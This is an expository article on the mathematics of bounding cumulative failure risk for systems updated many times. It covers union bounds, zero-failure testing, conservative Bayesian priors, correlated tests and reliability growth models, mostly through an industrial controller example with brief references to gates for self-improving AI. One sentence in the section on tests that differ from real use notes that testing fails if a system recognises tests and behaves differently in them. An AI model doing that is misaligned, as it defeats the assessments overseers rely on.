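# Bounding the total risk of failure in systems that are updated many times

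## What is being bounded, and how risk adds up over many updates

A bound on total risk is an upper limit on the probability that a system fails at least once over its whole life, counting every version put into use. The problem comes up wherever people keep changing a system that others depend on, such as the software of an airliner or a nuclear plant, a medical device that its manufacturer retrains on new patients, an automated vehicle, or, more recently, an AI system that proposes changes to itself. Any change can introduce a fault, and a finite number of tests leaves some chance of missing it. That chance may be tiny for one change. Working out whether it is still tiny after a thousand changes is mostly arithmetic, but it is easy to get wrong if the terms are not defined precisely.

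### A controller that changes every month

One example is a controller that shuts the fuel valve of an industrial furnace when the pressure gets too high. Its manufacturer has sold it to several hundred plants and sends them all new software on the first of each month. An *update* is any change to this software, whether an engineer rewrites ten lines or retrains a model inside the controller. A *version* is the software between two updates. While the manufacturer decides whether to release an update, the version in use is the *incumbent* and the changed one is the *candidate*.

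A *demand* is one occasion on which the controller must act, here one climb in pressure. A *failure* is the event in which it doesn't do its job, and a *fault* is whatever in the software causes that. These are roughly the definitions that Littlewood and Strigini (1997) gave to suppliers of the European Space Agency in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*. In their view, probability applies to software failures because nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, or which untried inputs would cause a failure. This uncertainty remains even though software doesn't wear out and a bug that spoils the response to one exact input will spoil it every time.

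The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the demands that a system receives in real use. Given a profile, each version has a *failure probability per demand*, written $p$, which is the chance that it fails on a demand picked at random from that profile. The same software can have a different $p$ in two plants that run their furnaces differently. An update that stops the software from failing on a set of inputs lowers $p$ by the probability of receiving one of them, but a bad repair can raise $p$ by causing failures on new inputs.

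*Exposure* is the amount of use, written $m$ for one version and $M$ for all versions together. Hours are the natural unit for a flight-control system, which works continuously, but demands make more sense for a protection system that sits idle until something goes wrong. Suppose all the plants together meet 100 demands a month and $p$ is 0.00001. If the demands are independent, the chance that the version fails at least once in its month is $1-(1-p)^{100}$, or very nearly 0.001.

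### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

The manufacturer could make three different promises. It could promise that the present version fails on at most one demand in 100,000, which is a claim about $p$. It could promise never to release a version that exceeds this limit. That is a claim about its *gate*, the rule that accepts or rejects candidates based on their test results, and the relevant probability is that of at least one *false acceptance* over the years. Or it could promise that no furnace will ever overheat because the controller failed. The relevant probability is then the *cumulative failure probability*, the chance of at least one failure in use over the whole sequence of versions.

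Cumulative risk depends on how many demands a system faces as well as on $p$. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compared three systems at the same values of $p$. A nuclear protection system that meets two demands a year for 30 years faces 60 demands over its lifetime. A flight-critical system on 400 airliners, each flying 300 times a year for 30 years, faces 3.6 million. A critical system in a car model that sells a million cars faces 3 billion. At one failure in ten million demands, the probability of a lifetime without failure is 0.999994 for the nuclear system, 0.698 for the airliner type and practically zero for the car model. With only 60 demands, even a system ten thousand times worse has a 94% chance of never failing, so a low cumulative risk may be little evidence that the software is reliable. Aviation sets its requirement on the cumulative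 risk. As cited by Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, the requirement is that no catastrophic failure should be expected in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

A subtler mistake is to confuse the chance that a gate passes a bad version with the chance that a deployed version fails in use. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) studies AI agents that carry out statistical tests, for example to decide whether one drug product delivers its active substance to the body like another. Its gate keeps the probability of ever deploying a version whose false positive rate exceeds 4.52% in the simulated conditions it covers to at most 0.005, over any number of updates. Each decision may still err up to 5% of the time, as with an ordinary significance test. If such an analyst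 tests a hundred unrelated pairs of products that are not equivalent, with a 5% chance of error on each, the chance of at least one false claim is over 99%, even though the gate has worked as intended. A bad version can also pass a gate and do no harm, because the next update replaces it before it meets a demand it would fail.

The severity of failures also matters. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the probability that a self-improving system ever adopts a change that does not improve a chosen score, but states that this does not bound catastrophic losses. An average score can rise while a rare disaster becomes more likely.

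Recent work on self-improving AI makes similar distinctions. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates the risk of a single state of the system from that of an accepted update and of a whole trajectory. It also distinguishes rates from exposure, since harmful incidents may increase only because there were more occasions for them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a bound for one round is not a lifetime guarantee. It also includes exposure that is easy to overlook, because a robot can break things while its makers test a candidate they later reject, or while they reset the machine afterwards. If the furnace manufacturer tests its candidates on live furnaces, the demands that arise during those tests belong in $M$ too.

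### The product formula and the union bound

Let $q_k$ be the probability that version $k$ fails at least once while it is in use, given that no earlier version has failed. The chance of getting through the first version is $1-q_1$. The chance of getting through the first two is $(1-q_1)(1-q_2)$, and so on, one factor for each version. The cumulative failure probability after $K$ versions is whatever remains:

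$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-\prod_{k=1}^{K}(1-q_k).$$

This *product formula* is exact even if the versions don't fail independently, because $q_k$ is defined as conditional on no earlier version having failed. Sun and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the errors of a gate that tests every candidate afresh at 95% confidence and so passes a bad one at most 5% of the time, whatever happened before. In the worst case, where every candidate is bad and has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one has passed exceeds one half after 14 updates. At 99.5% confidence, this takes 139 updates.

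For two versions the formula multiplies out to $q_1+q_2-q_1q_2$. Dropping the last term can only make the total larger, which gives the simplest case of the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If $F_k$ is the event that version $k$ fails, then

$$P(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_K)\le \sum_{k=1}^{K}P(F_k).$$

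The $P(F_k)$ here are unconditional probabilities. The inequality holds however the events depend on one another, because every outcome that contains a failure enters the sum on the right at least once.

The controller's risk is a constant 0.001 per update. A thousand updates would take 83 years at one a month, but under three years at one a night. The risk could instead shrink with each update, with the risk of update $k$ given by $q_k = 0.01/[k(k+1)]$.

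| Number of updates | Total at 0.001 each, independent | Union bound at 0.001 each | Union bound for the shrinking risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.990% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% | 0.999% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | above 100%, so useless | 0.9999% |

While the total risk is small, the two methods give nearly the same result, and the simpler sum is good enough. If the risk per update, $q$, stays constant, the total probability of failure approaches 1 as updates accumulate. The common claim that a billion self-modifications make failure nearly certain comes from the same calculation with more updates, and it depends on the assumption that $q$ stays constant.

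If version $k$ may fail with probability $0.01/[k(k+1)]$, the risks never add up to more than 1%. Since $1/[k(k+1)]$ equals $1/k-1/(k+1)$, neighbouring terms cancel, and the sum after $K$ updates is $0.01\,(1-1/(K+1))$. Wu and colleagues offer the same pattern as one way to divide an error budget among a gate's attempts. The pattern is severe when applied to failures in use. The first version may fail with probability 0.005, the hundredth with about one in a million, and the thousandth with about one in a hundred million.

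### Why a finite sum leaves a chance of never failing

A system can face some risk at every one of infinitely many updates and still have a good chance of never failing. With the shrinking risk above, the total is at most 1%, so the chance of never failing is at least 99%. More generally, the chance of never failing is positive whenever the $q_k$ add up to a finite number, even one as large as 3, and none of them equals 1. Because the sum is finite, the terms after some point add up to less than one half. By the union bound, the system survives all the versions after that point with probability above one half. Only finitely many versions come before it, each with a positive chance of survival, so the product of all these chances is positive.

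If the sum grows without limit, the chance of never failing is zero. This follows from the inequality $1-q\le e^{-q}$, which implies that the chance of surviving $K$ updates is at most $e^{-(q_1+\dots+q_K)}$. So it is not enough for the risk per update to fall towards zero. For example, if the risk at update $k$ is $0.01/k$, the sum grows without limit and failure is eventually certain, although the cumulative failure probability reaches one half only after about $7\times10^{29}$ updates.

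A finite sum does not guarantee safety either. If the $q_k$ add up to 3, then by the same inequality the chance of never failing is at most 5%. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, makes a finite sum one of two conditions for safe self-improvement. In one passage he calls a system that meets it "almost surely safe", which in probability theory means safe with probability one. The condition gives only a positive probability of never accepting an unsafe change, as he correctly states in his introduction. The terms of his sum also differ from the $q_k$. Each is the probability that the gate accepts a change *given that the change is unsafe*, so the risk of an update is that probability times the chance that the proposed change is unsafe.

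### When the risks share a cause

The 63% figure assumes that the thousand risks are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the manufacturer's test rig cannot reproduce one kind of pressure surge, in which case every version has the same undetected weakness and fails in its month with probability 0.1. Otherwise, no version fails. Each version still has a $0.01\times0.1=0.001$ probability of failing, but the probability that at least one version fails can never exceed 1%, however many updates follow.

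The product formula gives the same answer if it uses the conditional probabilities. Each month without a failure makes the blind spot less likely. The first version has $q_1=0.001$; after ten clean months the next version's probability of failure is about 0.00035, and after fifty it is about 0.000005. The chance of getting through $n$ versions is $0.99+0.01\times0.9^n$, which stays above 0.99 however large $n$ becomes. Rushby and colleagues use a formula of this shape for a single program facing $n$ demands, where the constant term is the probability that the program has no relevant fault at all. Applying it to a sequence of versions also requires assuming that no update introduces a new fault. If each update also adds an independent risk of 0.001, the total risk after a thousand updates is back above 63%.

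Dependence can also raise the total. Suppose a clock counter in the controller will overflow exactly once during the next thousand versions, at a moment nobody can predict, and cause the version then in use to fail. Each version again fails with probability 0.001, but the total is now 100%, which equals the union bound. Putting the plain 0.001 into the product formula gives 63% for the independent risks, the blind spot and the counter, which is correct only for the independent risks. The union bound gives 100% in all three cases, which is never too low but is a hundred times too high for the blind spot.

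Assuming independence is often cautious when the question is whether anything will ever fail, since the shared cause brought the total down from 63% to 1%, but it is dangerous elsewhere. Some protection systems have two software channels and fail only if both do, so a shared cause makes failure more likely. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from the position that nobody can be certain that the channels fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independent tests can also make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an undesirably large $p$ may still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. The blind spot is an example. Clean months in real furnaces are evidence against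 it, but a thousand more passes on the rig are not, because the rig would pass every version either way. The 1% therefore has to come from somewhere other than the rig's own results.

### Failures that can be repaired and failures that end the sequence

The calculations so far have treated any failure as final, but many systems can resume work after one. Littlewood and Strigini contrast an airline reservation system, where the total time out of service matters more than the number of breakdowns, with a flight-critical system, where any failure may be catastrophic and it is "merely academic" whether the software could have resumed work afterwards. A telephone exchange can have both minor and serious failures. Its operator can tolerate a modest rate of lost calls but needs very high reliability against losing the whole exchange, if only because that would cut off emergency calls. Littlewood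 and Strigini suggest setting a separate limit for each class of failure, or assigning a cost to each failure and limiting the probability that the total cost over a period exceeds some amount.

For failures that the makers can repair, the natural quantity to bound is the expected number of failing versions. It equals the sum of the versions' unconditional probabilities of failure, even when the failures are dependent. A thousand versions at 0.001 each give one failing version on average, both with independent risks and with the blind spot. With the blind spot, there is a 1% chance of about a hundred failing versions, and otherwise there are none. A manufacturer that pays for each failure would pay the same on average in both cases. In practice the blind spot would cost less, because engineers would presumably find the weakness after the first few failures and repair it. The repair would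 be another update, with its own risk.

If the first failure destroys the plant, it matters whether the chance of any failure is 63% or 1%, even when the average number of failures is the same. Nobody can estimate this risk by counting failures as they occur, because the count stays at zero until the first failure ends the sequence. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, usually from a long run of tests without a failure.

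## Testing a single version: what failure-free operation can show

Suppose the furnace controller's manufacturer is testing a candidate on its rig to find out whether it fails on at most one demand in 10,000. A computer picks pressure surges at random from the operational profile, and the candidate shuts the valve every time. The number of surges needed depends on what the manufacturer wants to claim afterwards. Every method of calculating that number assumes that nobody changes the candidate during testing.

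### The zero-failure formula

A version with failure probability $p$ passes one test with probability $1-p$. If the outcomes are independent, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The manufacturer wants a version at or over its limit to have only a small chance, $\alpha$, of passing them all. Of all such versions, one exactly at the limit is the most likely to pass, so it is enough to choose $n$ for that one. Setting $(1-p)^n=\alpha$ and taking logarithms gives $n=\ln(1/\alpha)/[-\ln(1-p)]$. When $p$ is small, $-\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $p$, so

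$$n\approx\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}.$$

With a limit of 0.0001 and $\alpha=0.05$ (95% confidence), $\ln 20$ is about 3.0 and the candidate needs about 30,000 demands without a failure. At 99% confidence, $\ln 100$ is about 4.6 and it needs about 46,000. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore takes only about 50% more demands, while a limit ten times stricter always takes ten times as many. According to Salako and Zhao, the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had a target of 0.0001 for its hardwired secondary protection system and a looser target of 0.001 for the software-based primary one. Showing that the software meets its target at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure.

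If the test plan allows one failure, a bad version can pass in two ways: with no failures, or with exactly one, at any of $n$ places in the sequence. The requirement becomes

$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}\le\alpha,$$

which takes about 47,400 demands at 95% confidence and 66,400 at 99%. The manufacturer has to choose its plan beforehand. If it plans for 30,000 clean demands, sees one failure and then extends the test to 47,400, a version at the limit gets a second chance to pass, and its total chance rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

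Engineers who find a failure will usually want to repair the fault, which gives them a new version. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume the repair made no difference, than to restart the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) recounts this result.

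### Confidence and posterior probability

The 95% means that any version with a $p$ of 0.0001 or more has at most a 5% chance of passing all 30,000 tests. It is not the probability that a version which has passed is good, because that also depends on how many bad versions go into the test.

Suppose the manufacturer tests 1,000 candidates over the years, of which 900 sit just over the limit and 100 never fail. About 45 of the 900 pass, along with all of the 100, so 31% of the versions that pass are bad. If only 100 of the 1,000 candidates were bad, about 5 of them would pass the same test at the same confidence level, along with the 900 good ones, so only 0.6% of the versions that pass would be bad.

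These shares are examples of a *posterior probability*, the probability of a claim given the test results. To calculate one, an assessor needs a *prior*, a probability distribution for $p$ that describes their beliefs before the tests. The assessor then applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior probability of each value of $p$ by $(1-p)^n$, the chance that a version with that value would pass, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

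People who claim to know nothing about $p$ often choose the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The posterior probability that $p$ is below a limit $b$ is then $1-(1-b)^{n+1}$. This reaches 95% one test earlier than the classical confidence does, and the closeness of the two results is probably one reason people still confuse posterior probability with confidence. But the uniform prior is a strange belief about a safety system. Before any tests, it gives the candidate only one chance in 10,000 of meeting its limit and a 50% chance of having a failure probability above one half.

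### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few assessors can defend a complete prior. They may have good evidence, from formal analysis of the code or the record of similar systems, that the developers reached a certain standard, but still be unable to say how likely each value of $p$ is. *Conservative Bayesian inference* starts from whatever they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Salako and Zhao (2024), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, work through an example with the same limit of 0.0001. The assessor is 75% confident that $p$ is at most 0.00001, the developers' goal, and has no further beliefs.

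The next step is to find the prior that fits this one belief and makes the posterior confidence as low as possible. It puts the whole 75% on exactly 0.00001, because a version with that value is the least likely to pass among those that meet the goal. It puts the other 25% just above 0.0001, because a version there is the most likely to pass among those that break the limit. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor can end up with after $n$ clean tests:

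$$\frac{0.75\,(1-0.00001)^n}{0.75\,(1-0.00001)^n+0.25\,(1-0.0001)^n}.$$

After 10,000 tests the two weights are $0.75\times0.905=0.679$ and $0.25\times0.368=0.092$, so the assessor's confidence has risen from 75% to 88%. It reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, a third fewer than the classical calculation requires, because the assessor started with a favourable belief. An assessor who starts out 50% confident in the goal needs about 32,700 tests, and one who starts out 10% confident needs about 57,100.

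The result is conservative only about what the assessor did not specify. If the 75% has no good basis, working out the worst case does not correct it. The worst-case prior also depends on the question, as Salako and Muhammad stress. The prior that is most pessimistic about whether $p$ meets a limit may not be the most pessimistic about whether the next hundred demands will pass without failure.

### Predicting the next failure-free period

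Plant owners presumably care more about the demands to come than about $p$. Under the uniform prior, the chance that the next $m$ demands all succeed after $k$ successes is

$$\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{k+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{k}\,dp}=\frac{k+1}{k+m+1}.$$

When $m$ equals $k$, this probability is only just over one half. A controller that has met 30,000 demands without a failure has about even odds of meeting another 30,000 without one. Its owners can be 99% sure of failure-free operation only for about the next 300 demands, or 1% of the number it has already met.

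Even this modest prediction depends heavily on the prior. Under the uniform prior, claiming a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will succeed requires 4,602 clean demands. Salako and Muhammad kept only three facts about that prior: the probabilities that $p$ lies below 0.000001, between 0.000001 and 0.0001, and above 0.0001. With the worst prior that fits these three numbers, the same claim requires 46,861 clean demands. The difference of about 42,000 tests comes from the exact shape of the uniform prior within those ranges, for which an assessor would rarely have any evidence. If one of the demands fails, the total rises to 9,229 under the uniform prior and to 52,320 in the worst case.

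After a single failure, the guaranteed chance that the next $m$ demands succeed can never exceed $(1-y)^m$, where $y$ is the upper end of the middle range. If $y$ is 0.0003 instead of 0.0001, this limit is 98.6% for 46 demands, so the belief is too weak to guarantee 99% again, however many successes follow.

### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

The even-odds result is discouraging when the requirement is very strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the numerical requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art, and that software in the most critical roles is usually not rigorously shown to meet them. A requirement in some safety-critical systems for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted the article, they recalled in *Validation of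 ultra-high dependability…* (2011). To show this at 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires about 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand copies running day and night 342 years. By the even-odds result, it would take a billion failure-free hours of testing to have an even chance of another billion.

Tests of a practical length can hardly distinguish an excellent version from a poor one at this level. A version that fails once in a billion hours has a 99.9% chance of passing a million hours of testing without failure, and one that fails a hundred times as often still has a 90% chance. A million failure-free hours would shift a Bayesian assessor's odds between the excellent version and a perfect one by only about 0.1%, so nearly all the confidence in a claim of such high reliability has to come from the prior. Butler and Finelli wrote in 1993 about the infeasibility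 of quantifying the reliability of life-critical software. Salako and Muhammad, who cite them, say that Bayesian methods can ease the difficulty only with priors that strongly influence the answer. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

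The problem is less extreme for automated vehicles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, which Salako and Zhao round to one and use as their limit. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is no worse than this takes about 275 million miles without a death, or about 435 million miles if one death occurs. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 fatal events, because the relative error of a count $k$ is roughly $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ at 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 events take 8.8 billion miles. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, by Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), summarises Kalra and Paddock as concluding that road testing was not enough on its own and calling for other methods and adaptive regulation.

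Frequent updates make these distances harder to reach. A thousand cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year need five and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If their maker updates them every month, each version drives about 4.2 million miles, and a version as dangerous as a human driver would have a 96% chance of driving that far without a death. Any longer record mixes several versions, and combining their evidence requires an argument about how the versions are related.

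### Tests that differ from real use

All these numbers depend on the test demands following the operational profile. They don't follow it on a rig that never produces one kind of surge, like the one in the earlier example. If that kind of surge makes up one in every thousand real demands and the candidate fails on all of them, its $p$ is at least 0.001, ten times the limit, however many tests it passes on that rig.

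Testers often depart from the profile on purpose. Makers of automated vehicles prefer to pick dangerous scenarios rather than wait for them to come up on the road. This can find faults sooner, but Zhao and colleagues show that it doesn't always. If the testers divide their effort equally among many types of scenario and the fault lies in a type that is common on the road, ordinary driving would have tested that type more often. The faults they find may also matter little. In a study of large IBM systems that Zhao and colleagues cite, more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

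Testers can still estimate $p$ from selected scenarios if they weight the failure rate for each type by its share of real use. Suppose fast surges make up 1% of the furnace controller's real demands but half of its tests, and the controller fails on 5 of 10,000 fast surges and none of 10,000 slow ones. The raw failure rate is 0.00025, while the weighted estimate is only $0.01\times0.0005=0.000005$. However, 10,000 slow-surge tests without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability on slow surges is below about 0.0003. Slow surges make up 99% of real use, so this uncertainty accounts for most of the upper bound on $p$, and the manufacturer still needs tens of thousands of ordinary tests.

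Simulation could supply them cheaply if it were accurate enough. In an invented example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The target is 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%. Reaching 95% also requires a better simulator, because more runs cannot remove its bias. Two percentage points is a workable tolerance for near misses, but it is 200 times the controller's limit. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a small real sample will usually contain no rare failures, and a simulator that wrongly produces none would appear to match it.

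The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice each one only half the time, a version passes a test with probability $1-p/2$, and the required number of tests doubles to 60,000. No number of tests is enough if testers never notice some kind of failure, or if the system can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

For some systems, it is hard to tell whether a failure occurred, even afterwards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that watches an automated car's plans and either allows them or intervenes. The outcome usually shows whether the monitor was right to allow a manoeuvre, but a safe outcome after it brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary, because the braking changed what happened. The assessor has to work out what would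 have happened without braking, typically in simulation, and the verdict then depends on the model.

### Tests that succeed or fail together

The formula relies most directly on the assumption of independence, since it multiplies $1-p$ by itself $n$ times. This assumption is reasonable for a protection system that resets between rare demands, but less so for an aircraft flying into worsening weather or for software whose internal state stays corrupted after one error.

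To allow for doubt about whether tests are independent, Salako and Zhao use a model with two unknowns: $p$, and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. If $\lambda$ equals $p$, the tests are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, successes and failures come in runs, and at $\lambda=1$ every test has the same outcome as the first. A version with a $p$ of 0.0001 then passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, so classical confidence that $p$ is below 0.0001 stays near zero however many tests the version passes.

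In the earlier example, suppose the assessor also gives a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated. The worst prior places this 1% on a version that is just over the limit and has $\lambda=1$. Putting these numbers into Salako and Zhao's result gives the following lowest possible confidence that $p$ meets the limit of 0.0001:

| Tests without a failure | Tests certainly independent | 1% chance of correlation |
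|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 30,000 | 97.8% | 96.2% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | above 99.99% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | practically 100% | 78.9% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 0.3% |

The doubt makes little difference at first, but the confidence then peaks at about 97.5% and falls towards zero. Even a version that fails only once in 100,000 demands is very unlikely to pass a million tests without a failure, whereas the correlated version almost always does. An implausibly long run without failures therefore suggests that the tests are unusually easy or that the rig isn't registering failures.

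The fall in confidence after good results depends on what the assessor believes about very small values of $p$. The worst prior treats 0.00001 as the lowest possible value, but a smooth prior that allows smaller values doesn't prevent the fall. In their other paper, Salako and Zhao gave three imaginary assessors smooth priors and a 5% doubt in each direction, and the confidence of all three rose and then fell. Confidence does not fall if the assessor gives a nonzero probability to the version having no faults at all, since a perfect version passes any number of tests. If the 75% in the table referred to a $p$ of exactly zero, confidence would keep rising, but only to 98.7%. After that, more clean tests could not distinguish a perfect version from a correlated one, and the assessor would have to investigate the rig.

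The opposite doubt, that failures might tend to alternate with successes, has almost no effect when nothing fails. A few failures can help in the long run, because a mixture of failures and successes rules out the possibility that all the tests share one outcome. In Salako and Zhao's vehicle example, the worst-case confidence can then approach certainty, but this takes far more testing, especially if the failures came one after another.

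### Failure records that leave out the type

Companies often collect operational data for other purposes, and the records may show that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Salako and Muhammad (2026) calculated how this omission affects an assessment of the monitor in the automated car. The monitor can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should, and the requirement limits the sum of the probabilities of these two failures. The assessor starts 90% confident that this sum is at most $1.09\times10^{-10}$ and wants to be 95% confident that it meets a somewhat looser limit.

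Until something fails, the assessor needs the same number of correct decisions whether or not the log would record the type of error. But suppose the monitor fails once after about $9\times10^{11}$ correct decisions. If the log doesn't record the type, roughly $10^{10}$ more correct decisions restore the 95%. If it does, about $10^{13}$ more are needed, a thousand times as many, even if the assessor can argue that neither type of error has a probability below $10^{-15}$. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the sum of the two probabilities, no number is enough.

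The more detailed log leads to the more pessimistic answer because it allows a worse explanation of the failure. Without separate minimums, the assessor must allow for the possibility that a monitor good enough to meet the limit never makes one of the two errors. In that case, if the log contains that error, the monitor does not meet the limit, however many successes follow. An assessor who sees only "one failure" cannot draw that conclusion, so a worst-case calculation on the less detailed data is too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of error types consistent with the record and keeping the lowest result. They warn that their results hold only between significant updates, because retraining the monitor or moving its decision threshold can change the probabilities of both errors.

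## Using the trend across versions: reliability growth models

A zero-failure test uses only the record of the current version. For a system that changes every month, this leaves out nearly everything its makers have observed, including all the failures that led to repairs. A *reliability growth model* uses that history by fitting a trend to the failures that occur while engineers repair the system, then extending the trend to estimate how often the system fails now and will fail later.

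These models require data from past failures, preferably dozens, so they can't be used for a failure that destroys the plant the first time it happens. The furnace controller can also fail less seriously, by shutting the valve when the pressure is normal, and the plant then loses a few hours of production. Suppose this has happened 100 times in the first 10,000 hours of operation, and engineers repaired the software after each unwanted shutdown. The data for a growth model are the hours of operation between successive unwanted shutdowns.

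### The main models

The National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, studied these methods for the Defense Department. *Software Reliability Growth* (2015), a chapter of its report, describes more than a dozen models, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the effect of a repair.

Jelinski and Moranda (1972) assumed that software starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, $N_0$, that every fault causes failures at the same rate $\phi$, and that each failure leads engineers to remove exactly one fault. Before the $i$-th failure, $N_0-i+1$ faults remain, so the failure rate is

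$$\lambda_i=\phi\,(N_0-i+1),$$

and the wait for that failure has an exponential distribution with mean $1/\lambda_i$. Every repair helps, and every repair helps equally.

Littlewood and Verrall treated the effect of a repair as uncertain. In their model, the failure rate after each repair is a random draw from a gamma distribution (a distribution over positive numbers) with shape $\alpha$ and a second parameter $\psi(i)$ that grows with the number of repairs, for example $\psi(i)=\beta_0+\beta_1 i$. The average wait for failure $i$ is $\psi(i)/(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha$ is above 1. If $\alpha=2$ and $\psi$ rises by 10% at a repair, the average wait also rises by 10%, but the new failure rate still has a 46% chance of being higher than the old one.

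Goel and Okumoto (1979) modelled the running count of failures instead of individual repairs. Their model is a *nonhomogeneous Poisson process*, in which the counts in separate periods are independent and the failure rate changes over time. The expected number of failures by time $t$ is

$$m(t)=a\,(1-e^{-bt}),$$

so the rate is $ab\,e^{-bt}$ and the total can never be expected to exceed $a$. Musa and Okumoto (1984) let the rate fall with the expected number of failures so far, $\mu$, as $\lambda=\lambda_0e^{-\theta\mu}$. Since $\lambda$ is also the speed at which $\mu$ grows, solving for time gives

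$$\mu(t)=\frac{\ln(1+\lambda_0\theta t)}{\theta},\qquad \lambda(t)=\frac{\lambda_0}{1+\lambda_0\theta t}.$$

Here the rate falls much more slowly, and the expected number of failures has no upper limit.

The model that American defence programmes use most began with hardware. Duane noticed in 1964 that when he plotted cumulative failures of aircraft accessories against cumulative test time, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line. Crow turned this into a Poisson process ten years later, and the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised it, which is why engineers call it Crow-AMSAA. The expected number of failures by time $T$, and the failure rate at that time, are

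$$N(T)=cT^{\beta},\qquad \lambda(T)=c\beta T^{\beta-1}.$$

The system is improving if $\beta$ is below 1, standing still if it equals 1, and getting worse if it is above 1.

### The same 100 failures under different models

Suppose the unwanted shutdowns follow the Crow-AMSAA curve $N(T)=T^{0.5}$, which gives the 100 failures in 10,000 hours. The average time between failures over the whole period is 100 hours. The present failure rate is $0.5\times10{,}000^{-0.5}=0.005$ per hour, so the mean time between failures is now 200 hours. The 100-hour average is lower because it includes early failures from faults that engineers have since removed.

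If the manufacturer freezes the software at this point, the model treats the failure rate of 0.005 per hour as constant. The chance of 200 hours without an unwanted shutdown is then $e^{-1}$, or 37%. If the repairs continue on the same curve, the mean time between failures is $2\sqrt{T}$, and doubling it to 400 hours takes another 30,000 hours of use and another 100 failures. Reaching a rate of one failure per billion hours would take $2.5\times10^{17}$ hours of use and half a billion failures.

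Other models can fit the same record. The table below shows the Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and Crow-AMSAA curves extended to 100,000 hours. Each curve gives exactly 100 failures and a failure rate of 0.005 per hour at 10,000 hours.

| Model | Failures by 1,000 hours | By 5,000 hours | By 10,000 hours | By 100,000 hours | Mean time between failures at 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 17 | 65 | 100 | 140 | about 16 million hours |
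| Musa-Okumoto | 21 | 68 | 100 | 232 | about 1,600 hours |
| Crow-AMSAA | 32 | 71 | 100 | 316 | about 630 hours |

The forecasts of the mean time between failures differ by a factor of more than 25,000. Yet halfway through the record the curves are only six failures apart, which is less than the random scatter of about eight in a count of about 70. (A Jelinski-Moranda model with 140 initial faults would follow the Goel-Okumoto curve on average.) The models are easier to tell apart in the first thousand hours, but the Crow-AMSAA rate is infinite at time zero. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015) points out that this doesn't match physical reality, so a poor fit there would be weak evidence about the later trend.

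### Checking past predictions

In their 1993 article, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that no model is accurate in all cases and that nobody can pick the right one in advance. They advised running many models on the particular product's failures to learn which predictions, if any, can be trusted.

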